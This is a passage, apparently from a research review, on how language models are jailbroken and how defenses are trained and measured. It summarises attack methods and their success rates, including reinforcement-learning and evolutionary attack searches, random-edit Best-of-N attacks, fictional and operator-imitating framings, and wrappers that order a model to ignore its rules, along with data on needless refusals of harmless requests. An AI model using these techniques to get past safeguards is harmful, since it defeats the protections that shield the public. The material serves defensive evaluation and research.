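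### Attacks from new families

Sharma and colleagues isolated the effect of variety better by keeping the amount of training data fixed and changing the number of transformations used to vary it. Filters trained with more transformations generally caught more jailbreaks at the same rate of false alarms. Larger filters also had a smaller performance gap between familiar and unfamiliar prompts. This supports Wei and colleagues' argument that a safeguard must be about as sophisticated as the model it protects, and suggests that a more capable filter can provide some of the missing coverage.

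The output filters did better on the unfamiliar jailbreaks than on the familiar ones. Sharma and colleagues explain that the transformations were new to the prompt filter, but the answers were not necessarily unusual. The unfamiliar jailbreaks also tended to make the model's answers worse, which may have made those answers look more suspicious. Filtering answers therefore reduces the number of forms of attack that training has to cover, which is also an aim of OpenAI's output-based training.

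Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DARWIN*, trained a guard on an expanding collection of attack strategies instead of a fixed one. The guard caught an average of 95.0% of harmful prompts across nine safety benchmarks, more than any other guard they tested. That fits the coverage explanation, but the average doesn't distinguish performance on new families of attacks from performance on familiar ones. Their method also searches for attacks that beat the current guard and trains on those, much as in Mądry's formula, so some of the advantage may come from this search instead of the greater variety.

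In *AttentionSwitch*, by contrast, more varied training data made no visible difference. This defense, which adjusts a small number of attention heads, rejected an average of 96.44% of attacks after training on plain harmful requests alone, 97.18% on suffixes alone, 98.32% on handwritten jailbreaks alone, and 96.58% on three families of prompts. However, rates this close to 100% leave little room for a difference.

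These results are compatible if the models already represent many of these attacks as harmful. A method that acts on the right attention heads may then need only a few kinds of example to link that representation to refusal, and the link would hold for other attack families too. HARC's results suggest that this would be harder when a code format makes the model represent a request as harmless.

### The cost in refused harmless requests

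Any defense can stop every jailbreak by refusing everything, so its success rate means little without its refusal rate on harmless prompts. Refusal rates are hard to compare because they depend on which harmless prompts the researchers choose. The version of AttentionSwitch trained on plain requests refused about 1.5% of ordinary harmless prompts, but 10.3% in a test designed to reveal needless refusals. Cunningham and colleagues' refusal rate of 0.05% comes from real traffic, most of which has nothing to do with weapons. Some of those refusals were presumably correct, so the rate of needless ones may be even lower.

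The average refusal rate over all traffic can be low even if the system often refuses a small group of users. Suppose that one request in 1,000 is about chemistry and the system refuses only chemistry requests. An overall refusal rate of 0.05% would then mean that it refuses half of them. Real refusals are surely less concentrated, but both versions of Constitutional Classifiers show the same tendency. In 2025, refusals increased more noticeably for chemistry questions, and in 2026 the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

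Developers can reduce needless refusals by covering harmless requests as broadly as harmful ones. Qi and colleagues put harmless prompts into the same disguises as harmful ones, as Jiang and colleagues had done with their look-alikes. Sharma and colleagues found that leaving out the list of permitted topics made their filters less robust as well as more prone to needless refusals. Better harmless examples help a filter distinguish harmless requests from harmful ones, so the developer can set a stricter cutoff and block more jailbreaks without refusing more harmless requests.

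## Search for attacks against models trained to resist them

Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 defenses and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the defenses' developers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero. They tested ten of the defenses against prompt injection, a related problem in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document that a model reads while working for another person. They tested the other two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, against jailbreaks. RPO adds a piece of text, optimized against known attacks, to the prompt. Circuit Breakers trains a model to redirect the hidden states that lead to harmful answers.

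The attacks came from four kinds of search, all of which propose attacks, score them, keep the best and revise them. The first used gradients, as GCG does. In the second, a language model without safety training wrote an attack, received the defended model's answer and a score, and tried again, for five rounds. It had 32 of these sessions per request, and reinforcement learning adjusted its weights toward attacks that scored well. This model was also given each defense paper's explanation of how the defense works. The third was an evolutionary search, in which a language model rewrote promising attacks from a growing pool. The fourth was a competition with more than 500 human participants and $20,000 in prizes.

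On HarmBench, the reinforcement-learning attacker succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers. Nasr and colleagues checked the attacks by hand to make sure they hadn't just fooled the automatic scoring.

The model behind the defense also mattered. In the prompt-injection tests on GPT-5 Mini, the evolutionary search succeeded between 47% and 81% of the time with a defense and 75% of the time without one. Nasr and colleagues predict that a larger budget would break this model too.

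As a group, people did better than the evolutionary search on the 29 prompt-injection scenarios that both attempted. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69% of them, with up to 800 queries per scenario. However, this compares the combined results of many people with a single run of the search. Of the three people who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best reached 75% and the other two did worse than the search. Automated search has also defeated classifiers that had withstood long human red-teaming.

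Nasr and colleagues set out to test whether each defense could be broken, but their query counts also give some idea of how much effort this took. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the evolutionary search typically needed 13 queries for its first success without a defense, and between 14 and 46 with one. These defenses therefore multiplied the number of queries by at most about three and a half, which hardly matters to an attacker who can automate them.

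### Why training on known attacks fell short

Three of the 12 defenses, including Circuit Breakers, train the model itself. Nasr and colleagues see the failure of these three as a repeat of what happened with image classifiers. They add that even when training included a search for attacks, the classifiers became robust only to the kinds of attack it searched for.

Circuit Breakers fits this explanation less well than the other two, since it mainly changes hidden states instead of teaching the model to resist particular prompts. Searching for attacks during training also doesn't guarantee that a defense will hold. Data Sentinel, another of the 12, used a detector trained with a min-max objective, but the reinforcement-learning attacker still got past it by redefining the model's task in ordinary language. The training search may never have included that kind of attack.

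### Putting the search inside the training loop

Howe and colleagues applied this kind of training to language models, mostly classifiers. Each round has four steps:

1. Take examples from the training set and run an attack on them against the current model.
2. Add the 200 new attacked examples to a pool.
3. Train the model on 1,000 examples, some from the pool and some without attacks.
4. Start again with the updated model, so that the next attacks aim at the weaknesses it still has.

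The last step makes this different from training on a fixed set. A suffix that worked against the model in round one may fail by round five, and the attack then has to search for another.

The experiments used six classification tasks, such as detecting spam and judging whether a film review is positive, because wrong labels are easy to count and even very small models can do these tasks. A seventh task, answering harmful requests, was only for models that already had safety training. The models came from two families, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 14 billion). On several tasks, five rounds of training against GCG cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size.

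The protection depended on where the gibberish appeared, though. In training, GCG's gibberish always came at the end of the text. When Howe and colleagues moved it to a point 90% of the way through, larger models kept most of their robustness and smaller ones kept less. When they put it at the beginning, no model resisted it reliably. This could be called a gap in coverage, since training never included gibberish at the beginning. But then a developer has to cover topics, forms of request and every place where an attacker might put ten tokens.

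### Whether attack or defense gains more from computation

The attacks became steadily more successful as they used more computation. For Pythia models on the spam task, an attack that used 0.0001% of the model's pretraining computation succeeded about half the time. After adversarial training that used 0.001% of the pretraining computation, the same attack succeeded less than 10% of the time.

Howe and colleagues measured how much computation an attacker needed to reach a 2% success rate as the developer used more computation for training. Attack computation grew roughly as defense computation raised to a power s, and s was below 1 for every model size, so the attacker has the advantage at any given size. If s were 0.5, for example, a developer who used four times as much computation would force the attacker to use only twice as much.

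Howe and colleagues think this could change as models grow. Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training to reach a given level of robustness, though each round took more compute. Attacking them also took more compute, partly because the attacker has to run the model for every query. Overall, for the same amount of training compute, larger models took more compute to attack. If this trend continues, attacking a model will eventually take more compute than defending it. Size alone wasn't enough, however, since without adversarial training, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool on the spam task than one with 124 million.

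This is a long extrapolation from classifiers and short suffixes. The comparison also leaves out that the developer trains the model once, while the attacker must search again for each example. That difference favors the developer unless one attack works on many requests, as Zou and colleagues' suffixes did.

### Searching hidden states instead of text

Searching for adversarial text at every training step takes a lot of compute. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) explains that developers can save most of that compute by instead changing embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens when they enter the model. Embeddings can change by tiny amounts, so projected gradient descent works on them much as it does on pixels. Latent adversarial training extends this approach to the hidden states in later layers.

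*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) describes one version. Each training example has a prompt, a harmless answer and a harmful one. If δ is the change to the hidden states and L is the loss on an answer, training solves

min over θ, max over δ of [ L(harmless answer) − L(harmful answer) ]

For 16 steps, the search adjusts δ to make the harmful answer more probable and the harmless one less probable, while keeping the length of δ below 6. Training then adjusts the weights θ to do the opposite with δ still in place. In the paper-boat example, the prompt remains the plain question throughout. The search shifts the model's internal state to make it more likely to explain the folds, and the model learns to refuse anyway.

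This method is attractive because every jailbreak, whatever its wording, has to work through the model's hidden states. A model that resists harmful changes there might also resist prompts that nobody has written yet. But the changes that a search finds when it starts from a plain question may not resemble those caused by a request hidden in a story or a cipher.

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, retested several of these methods on Llama 3 8B with 100 harmful requests. One of their attacks, inpainting, uses a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage. The attacker supplies the start of a harmful answer, and the diffusion model writes prompts that would naturally come before it. These are the attack success rates:

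| Training | GCG | PAIR | Random edits | Inpainting | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| Search over embeddings | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| Search over hidden states | 9% | 15% | 0% | 94% | 94% |
| Circuit Breakers | 3% | 9% | 56% | 92% | 94% |
| Search over text and embeddings (MixAT) | 4% | 3% | 2% | 77% | 77% |
| Wider data only | 20% | 13% | 88% | 23% | 88% |
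| Wider data and search over embeddings | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% |

The last column also counts plain requests that succeeded on repeated tries.

Hu and colleagues explain the pattern by separating two errors. Adversarial training looks for the worst change near each training prompt, and it can fail because that search is weak or because the training prompts are a poor sample of what people might write. Most earlier work improved the search but kept a small, fixed set of prompts. This explanation also fits R2D2, the model that resisted GCG suffixes but not questions in the past tense.

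Their own method, in the last row, first widens the training data. A diffusion model generates 1,000 prompts for each harmful behavior, and the researchers keep the 16 that work best on the target model, then search over embeddings around those during training. Going from one prompt per behavior to 16 cut inpainting's success rate from 54% to 22%. The gain depended on which prompts were used, not only on how many. With settings chosen to make the models equally willing to answer harmless prompts, training on the 16 most effective prompts stopped 78% of inpainting attacks, while training on the 16 least effective stopped 39%.

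The table comes close to a direct comparison of the two explanations. Wider data alone protected the model against most of the fluent prompts but barely against random edits. Searching over embeddings or hidden states did the reverse. If Llama 3's only problem were coverage, wider data should have helped more against random edits, which leave the request in plain English. If its only problem were robustness to small changes, the search should have helped more against inpainting. The model seems to have both weaknesses, and each remedy mostly fixed the one it targeted.

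This evidence has limits. The same method produced the inpainting prompts for training and testing, so the drop from 98% to 23% shows generalization within an attack family, not to a new one. The combined method also made the model less useful, as its compliance fell from 66% to 46% on harmless prompts that often sound dangerous. Low attack success rates can also depend on the attacker. GCG succeeded only 3% of the time against Circuit Breakers here, while Nasr and colleagues' reinforcement-learning attacker reached 100% on a different set of requests.

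### Trying again many times

The "random edits" in the table are an attack called Best-of-N. The attacker randomly scrambles some letters and changes some capitalization in a harmful request, sends it, and repeats this with new edits until one version works. The new edits don't depend on earlier refusals.

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* measured success after 1,000 tries on each of 159 HarmBench requests. Random edits had worked on 93% of them with GPT-4.1 mini and 98% with Llama 3.1 8B. With a second judge, both figures were about 88%. The paper also derives a formula for predicting large budgets from small ones:

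share still resisting after N tries ≈ share still resisting after n tries × (n/N)^α

A small α means that many requests are very resistant to the attack. If the attack still fails on 30% of requests after 100 tries and α is 0.4, it will still fail on about 12% after 1,000. On average, predictions made from 100 tries were within 1.7 percentage points of the measured rates at 1,000.

The ranking of attacks can change with the number of tries, so a developer who tests only single tries may miss the attack that is stronger over many. On GPT-4.1 mini, a model trained to write adversarial suffixes did better than random edits on the first try. By the fifteenth try, random edits were ahead, and after 1,000 tries they led by 93% to 75%.

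Biroli ran a similar experiment with up to 10,000 tries on two small Qwen models, adding random noise to the embeddings instead of the text. The formula above implies that each tenfold increase in tries cuts the share of requests the model still resists by the same factor. Biroli found that the factor grew, so additional tries reduced the share more than the formula predicts. When both approaches used data from 100 tries to predict the share after many more, Biroli's estimate was off by a factor of about 1.2 and the older formula's by 1.7 to 2.

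But near-total success after thousands of tries may partly be due to the judge's mistakes. With that many answers to grade, even a judge that rarely raises false alarms can count a request as successful when the model resisted every try. In Biroli's data, two judges graded the same answers, and one flagged 4.4% of them while the other flagged 0.3%. People who checked a sample from one model agreed with 14% of the first judge's flags and 79% of the second's. Under the stricter labels, as many as 43 of the 400 requests never succeeded.

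An attacker who tries many times also has to recognize which answer is good. *The Great Pretender* therefore counts a request as broken only if every try succeeds, while the usual count requires only one success. If each try works half the time, five tries give a success rate of 97% by the usual count and 3% by the stricter one. The usual count is still right for an attacker who can check the answers.

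### Whether longer reasoning helps

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Letting them write more is an appealing defense because the developer doesn't need to know the attack in advance. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested this defense on OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini. In one task, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem while the attacker tried to make it answer 42. Attacks like this worked less often as the models reasoned for longer, and in many cases the success rate approached zero.

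The results were different for harmful requests. A second model had up to 25 tries to rewrite each request, and it usually succeeded within a few, however long the target reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this more to the test than to the model. The attacker often removed the harmful intent and asked for general information that the target's rules allowed, but the judge still counted the answer as harmful. In the paper-boat example, the attacker would ask which folded shapes float best.

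Longer reasoning by the model seems to have roughly doubled the number of attempts human red-teamers needed per successful attack. Forty red-teamers averaged 11.0 attempts at the lowest level of reasoning and 22.6 at the highest. They averaged about 16 at the three levels in between, so the increase was not steady, and each average comes from only 20 successes.

Open models show a similar split. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) varied the reasoning length of 12 models from 100 to 16,000 tokens. With more reasoning, QwQ-32B ignored about 75% of injected instructions, up from about 35%. But refusals of harmful requests hardly changed, with Qwen3 8B staying at around 70%. Longer reasoning can even reduce robustness if users can read it, because harmful material may appear there before the model refuses. When Wu and colleagues scored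 the reasoning itself, robustness on harmful requests fell by 20% to 40% as the reasoning got longer.

One reason may be that the model has mostly settled on refusing or complying before it starts to reason. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) trained a probe on four open models to predict from the hidden state at the first reasoning token whether the final answer would be a refusal. Its AUROC was between 0.84 and 0.95. When they cut the reasoning off after its first 20% and sampled several answers from that point, the answers nearly always agreed. Turning reasoning on changed the usual outcome for at most 30% of prompts, and no model became better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

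McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, argue that extra computation helps most when the model's training data already reflects the components of the attacked input. In their test on models that accept pictures, an attacker adjusted the pixels to make each model repeat an insult written in the picture, and the researchers added an instruction to ignore any such text. The instruction made the attack much harder against a model with extensive adversarial training but didn't help a model with none. An instruction, or more time to think about it, can protect a model only if the model can follow instructions on a distorted input. If this also holds for text, reasoning will add to what training has covered but won't replace it.

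### When the search finds an ordinary sentence

Many of the attacks these searches find are easy to read. One that worked against RPO presented its request as research for a spy thriller, and one that worked against another defense imitated instructions from the system's operator. Someone who favors the coverage explanation can therefore reply that search mostly finds framings that training left out. On this view, each success gives the developer another framing to cover, and searches should take much more effort as the gaps close. Hu and colleagues' inpainting results give this reply some support.

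But fluent wording alone is weak evidence, because the reinforcement-learning and evolutionary attackers are language models and will write fluent prompts whatever weakness they exploit. Fiction is also one of the oldest kinds of jailbreak, so developers are unlikely to have overlooked it.

The amount of search an attack needs is more informative than its wording. Against Data Sentinel, the attacker's early prompts failed. Partway through training, it found a few that partly worked, then refined them into a precise attack on details of that defense. The final attack was in plain English but behaved like an adversarial example, because ordinary attempts didn't find it. Gemini 2.5 Pro typically withstood only 13 queries, which suggests a gap in what its safety training covers, since a framing that works so quickly can't be rare.

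To classify the spy thriller, researchers would have to count how many other thrillers work without being optimized. Wider coverage has not yet stopped all attacks. After Hu and colleagues combined wider data with a search during training, 36% of requests to Llama 3 8B and 18% of requests to Qwen2.5 14B still succeeded with at least one of their attacks. None of those attacks had been redesigned to beat the new method.

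## How to measure jailbreak resistance under each explanation

If jailbreaks exploit gaps in coverage, a developer needs to find those gaps by testing a broad sample of harmful requests across topics, languages and formats, and reporting a separate result for each combination. An average can hide the gaps, and an attacker only has to find one. For example, if a model gives harmful answers 1% of the time in 19 combinations and 60% of the time in the twentieth, say chemistry questions written as code, its average is about 4%.

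If jailbreaks are a failure of robustness, a broad sample of prompts will miss most of those that jailbreak the model, because only a search finds them. The developer then needs to know how much effort the easiest reliable attack takes.

### Testing many kinds of request

The *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, published in October 2026, covers 11 kinds of harm, from violent crime to defamation, with 24 requests for each. The testers sent every request to eight open models, first in plain form and then inside known jailbreaks. They used the same settings and the same judge for both, so a change in the results should come from the jailbreak. The benchmark's main measure is the Resilience Gap:

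RG = NVR(baseline) − NVR(attack)

The non-violating rate (NVR) is the share of answers that meet the benchmark's safety standard. For most harms, an answer violates the standard if it treats the harm as acceptable or gives practical help with it.

Take violent crime as an example. The 24 plain requests produced 192 answers from the eight models, and 3 of them were unsafe, so the baseline NVR was 98.44%. Under attack, 16.67% of the answers were unsafe and the NVR was 83.33%. The Resilience Gap is 98.44 − 83.33, or 15.11 percentage points. These are some of the results:

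| Harm | Unsafe answers, plain | Unsafe answers, under attack | Resilience Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.20 |
| Intellectual property | 14.06% | 22.66% | 8.60 |
| Hate | 17.71% | 21.79% | 4.08 |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 |
| All 11 harms | 11.08% | 18.65% | 7.57 |

The rates for all 11 harms lie within eight points of each other under attack but span almost 19 points for plain requests. So the models handled plain requests much more safely on some topics than on others, but most of that difference disappeared once the request was in a wrapper. The plain rates don't show how models handle each topic in general, because MLCommons chose requests that most models in an earlier screening had answered safely and at least two had not.

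The format of a request affected the rate of unsafe answers more than its topic did. Role-play and templates produced unsafe answers 35.7% of the time, and wrappers that ask for a fixed structure did so 32.8% of the time. Encodings, direct orders to ignore the rules and small changes to the text each had rates between 12.0% and 14.9%, not far above the rate for plain requests. The coverage explanation predicts large differences between formats, but the low rate for encodings may only mean that some models couldn't read them.

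The three smaller models had an average gap of about 21 points. The published averages imply that the five larger ones had an average gap of about zero, and three of those gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. MLCommons can't tell whether these three learned to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, didn't understand the requests, or were scored incorrectly by the judge.

It would help to also test harmless requests in the same wrappers. If a model refuses to let the old sailor teach a child to tie a knot, it has learned to refuse the persona regardless of the request. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) partly addresses this problem with an index that combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless requests about the same type of harm that it answers.

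A model can also have a small Resilience Gap and still be unsafe. A model whose rate of unsafe answers rises from 30% to 32% has a gap of 2 points, while one whose rate rises from 1% to 11% has a gap of 10, but the second is much safer in both conditions. Evaluations should therefore report both rates along with the gap.

The published results are still too coarse for finding gaps in coverage. MLCommons gives each model an overall gap, but it pools the results for each harm and each format over all the models, and it doesn't break them down by language. It withholds the finer results partly because 24 requests per harm are too few. If a model answers all 24 safely, its true rate of unsafe answers could still be as high as about 12%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 requests, all answered safely. Testing every combination of 11 harms, 8 formats and 5 languages would take 132,000 prompts,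 300 for each of the 440 combinations. A machine could grade that many answers, but it is far too many for people.

### The price of a reliable attack

FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) measures the cost of jailbreaking models in five areas: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. It counts an attack as universal if it works on at least 75% of the requests in one area. An attack that works on only one request is of little use to someone with many questions.

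They broke public jailbreaks down into 67 components, such as a persona, an encoding or a follow-up question, and combined these at random into 1,000 attacks. To save money, they first tried each attack on 8 requests per area and dropped it if it worked on fewer than half. They tried the remaining attacks on 24 new requests, then ran those that passed again on the full set of 72.

This search found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. An experienced red-teamer then put together 500 attacks by hand, which raised the counts to 385 for Grok and 231 for Gemini but left the other two at zero. Finding one universal jailbreak by random search cost an average of $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini.

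An attacker needs only one jailbreak, however, and can stop after finding it. Timm and colleagues therefore make a second estimate, which is roughly

cost = price per try × tries per attack × attacks tested before one succeeds × correction for near-duplicates

Suppose that each try costs $0.05. Every attack gets 8 tries, and the one in ten that passes gets 95 more, which makes 17.5 tries on average. If one attack in 50 is universal, the attacker spends about $44. The correction raises this if the successful attacks are mostly variations on one idea, because an attacker who misses the idea misses all of them. With a correction of 1.5, the cost is about $66. The actual estimates are:

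| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

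Even in its weakest area, Gemini costs slightly more than $300 to break by this estimate. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* uses the simpler averages when it reports that both models broke for under $300. It also gives $24 for Grok in the cyber area, where the second estimate is $206. An attacker who skipped the cheap first test would pay about five to eleven times as much as the table shows. The order of the models is the same under all these methods, so the prices are more useful for comparing models than for predicting what an attacker would pay.

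The $14,200 is a lower limit rather than a measured cost, because nobody found an attack at that price. If none of a large set of random attacks works, a tester can be 95% confident that an average set of the same size would contain fewer than about three that do. That sets a lower limit on how long an attacker drawing from the same pool would have to search. The limit depends on how many attacks FAR.AI tried, so the identical figures for Claude and GPT don't mean that the two are equally resistant.

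The pool also leaves out attacks that adapt to the target's answers, such as GCG and newer automated methods. Timm and colleagues excluded them because they cost more to run, though they say such attacks can be particularly effective against the best-defended models. This is a serious omission for testing the robustness explanation, since adaptive attackers have broken many defenses that held against fixed lists of attacks. The leaderboard is closer to a coverage test, with results reported in dollars. Even the expert's attacks seem to have exploited the same weak spots as the random ones, because the success rates of both sets rose and fell together across the two weaker models and five areas (rank correlation 0.93).

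FAR.AI ran the tests in June and July, and OpenAI and Google have since released newer models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. For help with chemical weapons, it is 1.4% with GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% with Gemini 4 Neon, both released in November 2026. For biological weapons, it is 2.9% and 6.2%. In a public competition that month, people who could adapt their attacks succeeded on 0.3% of attempts against the most resistant model, GPT-6.1 Terra, and 11.4% against the least resistant, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of success after about 230 attempts on Terra and 6 on Nemotron. These figures count single successes, so they can't be converted into the price of a universal jailbreak.

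Jailbreak resistance can also be measured by the time an expert needs to break a model. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, reports that it takes about 5 hours to jailbreak a model for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. For some models, the time rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months, but the institute's testers still broke every system.

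### Counting computation

*Risk Under Pressure* counts the arithmetic operations an attack needs, including those for running the target, the attacker's own model and the judge. Unlike a dollar figure, this count doesn't change when a company changes its prices. Processing L tokens with a model of N parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) takes about 2 × N × L operations, so a 250-token answer from a model with 7 billion parameters takes about 3.5 trillion. One step of GCG, as set up in the paper, tests 128 candidate prompts and calculates a gradient. For a 100-token prompt and the same model, that takes about 180 trillion operations. A benchmark that gives each attack ten steps would count generating one answer and running one GCG step as equal.

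The paper summarizes each attack by the average computation spent per request when half the requests have succeeded. One comparison is between Qwen3 4B and a version with extra safety training by reinforcement learning, in trillions of operations:

| Attack | Qwen3 4B | With extra safety training |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | not reached in ten steps | 189.0 |
| PAIR | 31.3 | 44.8 |
| Ready-made templates | 21.2 | 24.5 |

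A tester who used only PAIR would conclude that the training had raised the resources an attacker needs by 43%. An attacker who can choose would use the templates, which required only 16% more after training. GCG became easier. The paper attributes this to the training prompts, which were adversarial prompts in natural language and may not have prepared the model for optimized strings of tokens.

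Larger models also look more robust on this scale than they are. GCG needed 20 times as much computation against the Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters as against the one with 0.5 billion, but each step against the larger model takes about 15 times as much. Resistance did improve a little, since GCG's success rate after ten steps fell from 99% to 73%. The templates needed less than three times as much computation against the larger model, and they still worked on 94% of requests.

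*Risk Under Pressure* is more useful for learning how to measure attacker effort than for estimating the worst case, because it tried three attacks on models with at most 8 billion parameters, stopped after ten steps, and adapted none of the attacks to a defense. Outsiders don't know the parameter count, N, of closed models, so they have to measure effort in dollars or hours instead.

### What each measure misses

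Developers can train on a public test set, deliberately or by accident. The score then improves, although the model may be no safer against other attacks. MLCommons keeps its attack prompts secret for this reason, though the underlying requests come from a public practice set. Gray Swan also keeps its test items private. Even a secret test set becomes outdated as attackers invent formats it doesn't include.

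Old attacks are still worth running because a failure reveals a known vulnerability that nobody has fixed. A developer learns very little when a model withstands a two-year-old jailbreak.

A developer can't tell from the cost of an attack what to repair. The technical report gives $58 as the price of an attack on Grok that works in at least one area. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* says $58 was enough for an attack that worked in every area, but the report doesn't support this, because no attack on Grok was universal in biology.

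The breakdown by area is more useful. When Timm and colleagues sent the plain requests to Gemini, Google's system blocked at least 97% of those about biology before they reached the model, but no more than 3% in any other area. Biology was also the only area where Gemini held. Google's obvious next step is to try the same kind of filter in the other four areas, which nobody could have worked out from "$278". (Filters aren't the only way to hold, since OpenAI's system blocked hardly any of the plain chemical requests in advance and GPT-5.6 Sol still resisted every attack there.)

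In *Risk Under Pressure*, jailbreaking the safety-trained Qwen model took about five times as much computation for harassment, which needed the most, as for cybercrime, which needed the least. The paper suggests that safety data covers some harms much better than others, which fits the coverage explanation, but it didn't count the examples in that model's training data.

### Judges, repeated answers and settings

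Both measures need a judge, and the judges in these two projects tend to err in opposite directions. Compared with human labels, MLCommons's judge flagged 37.9% of safe answers as unsafe and missed 16.4% of unsafe ones. FAR.AI's judge flagged only 2.3% of the answers that weren't jailbroken but missed 23.6% of those that were.

The error rates MLCommons published for its judge are hard to reconcile with its benchmark results. By the formula given earlier, a judge that flags 37.9% of safe answers would report at least 37.9% of answers as unsafe, even if all of them were safe, but the benchmark reported only 11.08% and 18.65%. The judge must have flagged a far smaller share of safe answers in the benchmark than among the 859 answers that people labeled, which came from only 15 requests. So the published error rates can't be used to correct the results.

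Even when the same judge grades answers to plain and wrapped requests, its error rates can differ between the two and distort the Resilience Gap. Suppose 5% of answers are unsafe with or without a wrapper, and the judge catches 90% of these. If it wrongly flags 10% of safe answers to plain requests but 20% of safe answers to wrapped ones, which are harder to grade, the measured unsafe rates will be 14% and 23.5%. The measured Resilience Gap will be 9.5 points, even though the jailbreak had no effect.

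Successful attacks that the judge misses matter more for the cost measure. FAR.AI's judge missed a third of the harmful biology answers in the labeled sample. At that rate, an attack that worked on every biology request would score about 67%, below the 75% needed to count as universal. The judge's misses may therefore explain some of the apparent strength in biology, but they can't explain all of it, because the same tests found ten universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3, the version before Grok 4.5.

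A model's answers also vary when the prompt stays the same. Timm and colleagues sent each of their 360 plain requests ten times. Grok 4.5 gave at least one harmful answer to 15 of the requests, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol to one each, and Claude Fable 5 to none. In *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation*, Zhou and Wang (2026) fixed different openings of an answer and sampled many continuations of each. Some openings led to harmful text even where the model's answer had looked safe. They also found that the strongest attack before a defense adapts isn't always the strongest afterwards, so a developer who changes a defense should rerun all the attacks, not only the one that was strongest before.

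Developers and users can also change a model's operating state, for example with a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation). In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) prepared jailbreaks for seven older open models with the default settings, then reused them with system prompts that gave the models one of five personalities, such as conscientious or extraverted. None of these prompts concerned safety, and harmful requests without a jailbreak failed in every state. One attack's success rate on Llama 2 7B rose from 2% to 58%, while a different attack's success rate on Llama 3.1 8B fell from 54% to 2%.

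In 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one personality made the attack more successful than the default did. That is close to what we would expect if the default were one of six interchangeable settings, because at least one of the other five would then beat it five times in six, or in about 17.5 of the 21 combinations. This suggests that the default has no special status and that a test using only the default can greatly overstate or understate an attack's success. No personality was consistently the most dangerous. The conscientious one produced the 56-point rise on Llama 2 7B, but changed the success of the other two attacks on that model by only four and zero points.

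The jailbreak resistance of newer commercial models also depends on their settings and on the number of turns in an attack. Cisco's *proprietary problems*, a report on 15 such models, found that multi-turn attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast had a success rate almost 45 points lower with reasoning mode switched on. Attacks on Gemini 3 Pro gained more than 54 points when they continued over several turns, while attacks on three Amazon models became less successful. MLCommons tests only single messages, so it would miss differences like these.

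### A protocol that reports both

A developer could combine the two measures in five steps:

1. Write down the threat model and the harms that matter, and say whether the test covers the bare model or the whole product with its filters.
2. Build a grid of harms, formats and languages. Each cell needs plain harmful requests, the same requests in wrappers, and harmless requests in the same wrappers. Keep some of the wrappers secret and replace them for every new model.
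3. Run each prompt several times, with the default system prompt and a few ordinary alternatives. Have people check a sample of the judge's decisions in every format, and report each cell with its margin of error.
4. Give an adaptive attacker a growing budget, and record what it spends before it has an attack that works on 75% of new requests for one kind of harm. Run this search once without restrictions and once only within formats that the safety training covered.
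5. Report the grid together with the lowest cost and the cell in which the search found the attack.

The 75% in step 4 is FAR.AI's choice, and a developer worried about harms where one answer is enough should set it much lower. These are the main combinations of results and what they suggest doing next:

| Grid | Search | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Some cells are weak | Finds cheap attacks in those cells | Add harmful and harmless examples for those cells, then retest with new wrappers |
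| All cells are strong | Finds a cheap attack in a format missing from the grid | Add the format to the grid and to training, and see whether similar formats improve too |
| All cells are strong | Finds a cheap attack in a format that training covered | Search for attacks during training, add a filter that reads the answers, and measure the cost again |
| Some cells are weak | Finds no reliable attack within the budget | Read the failures, check the judge, and start the next search from the prompts that worked |
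| All cells are strong | Finds no reliable attack within the budget | Try a larger budget and other kinds of attacker |

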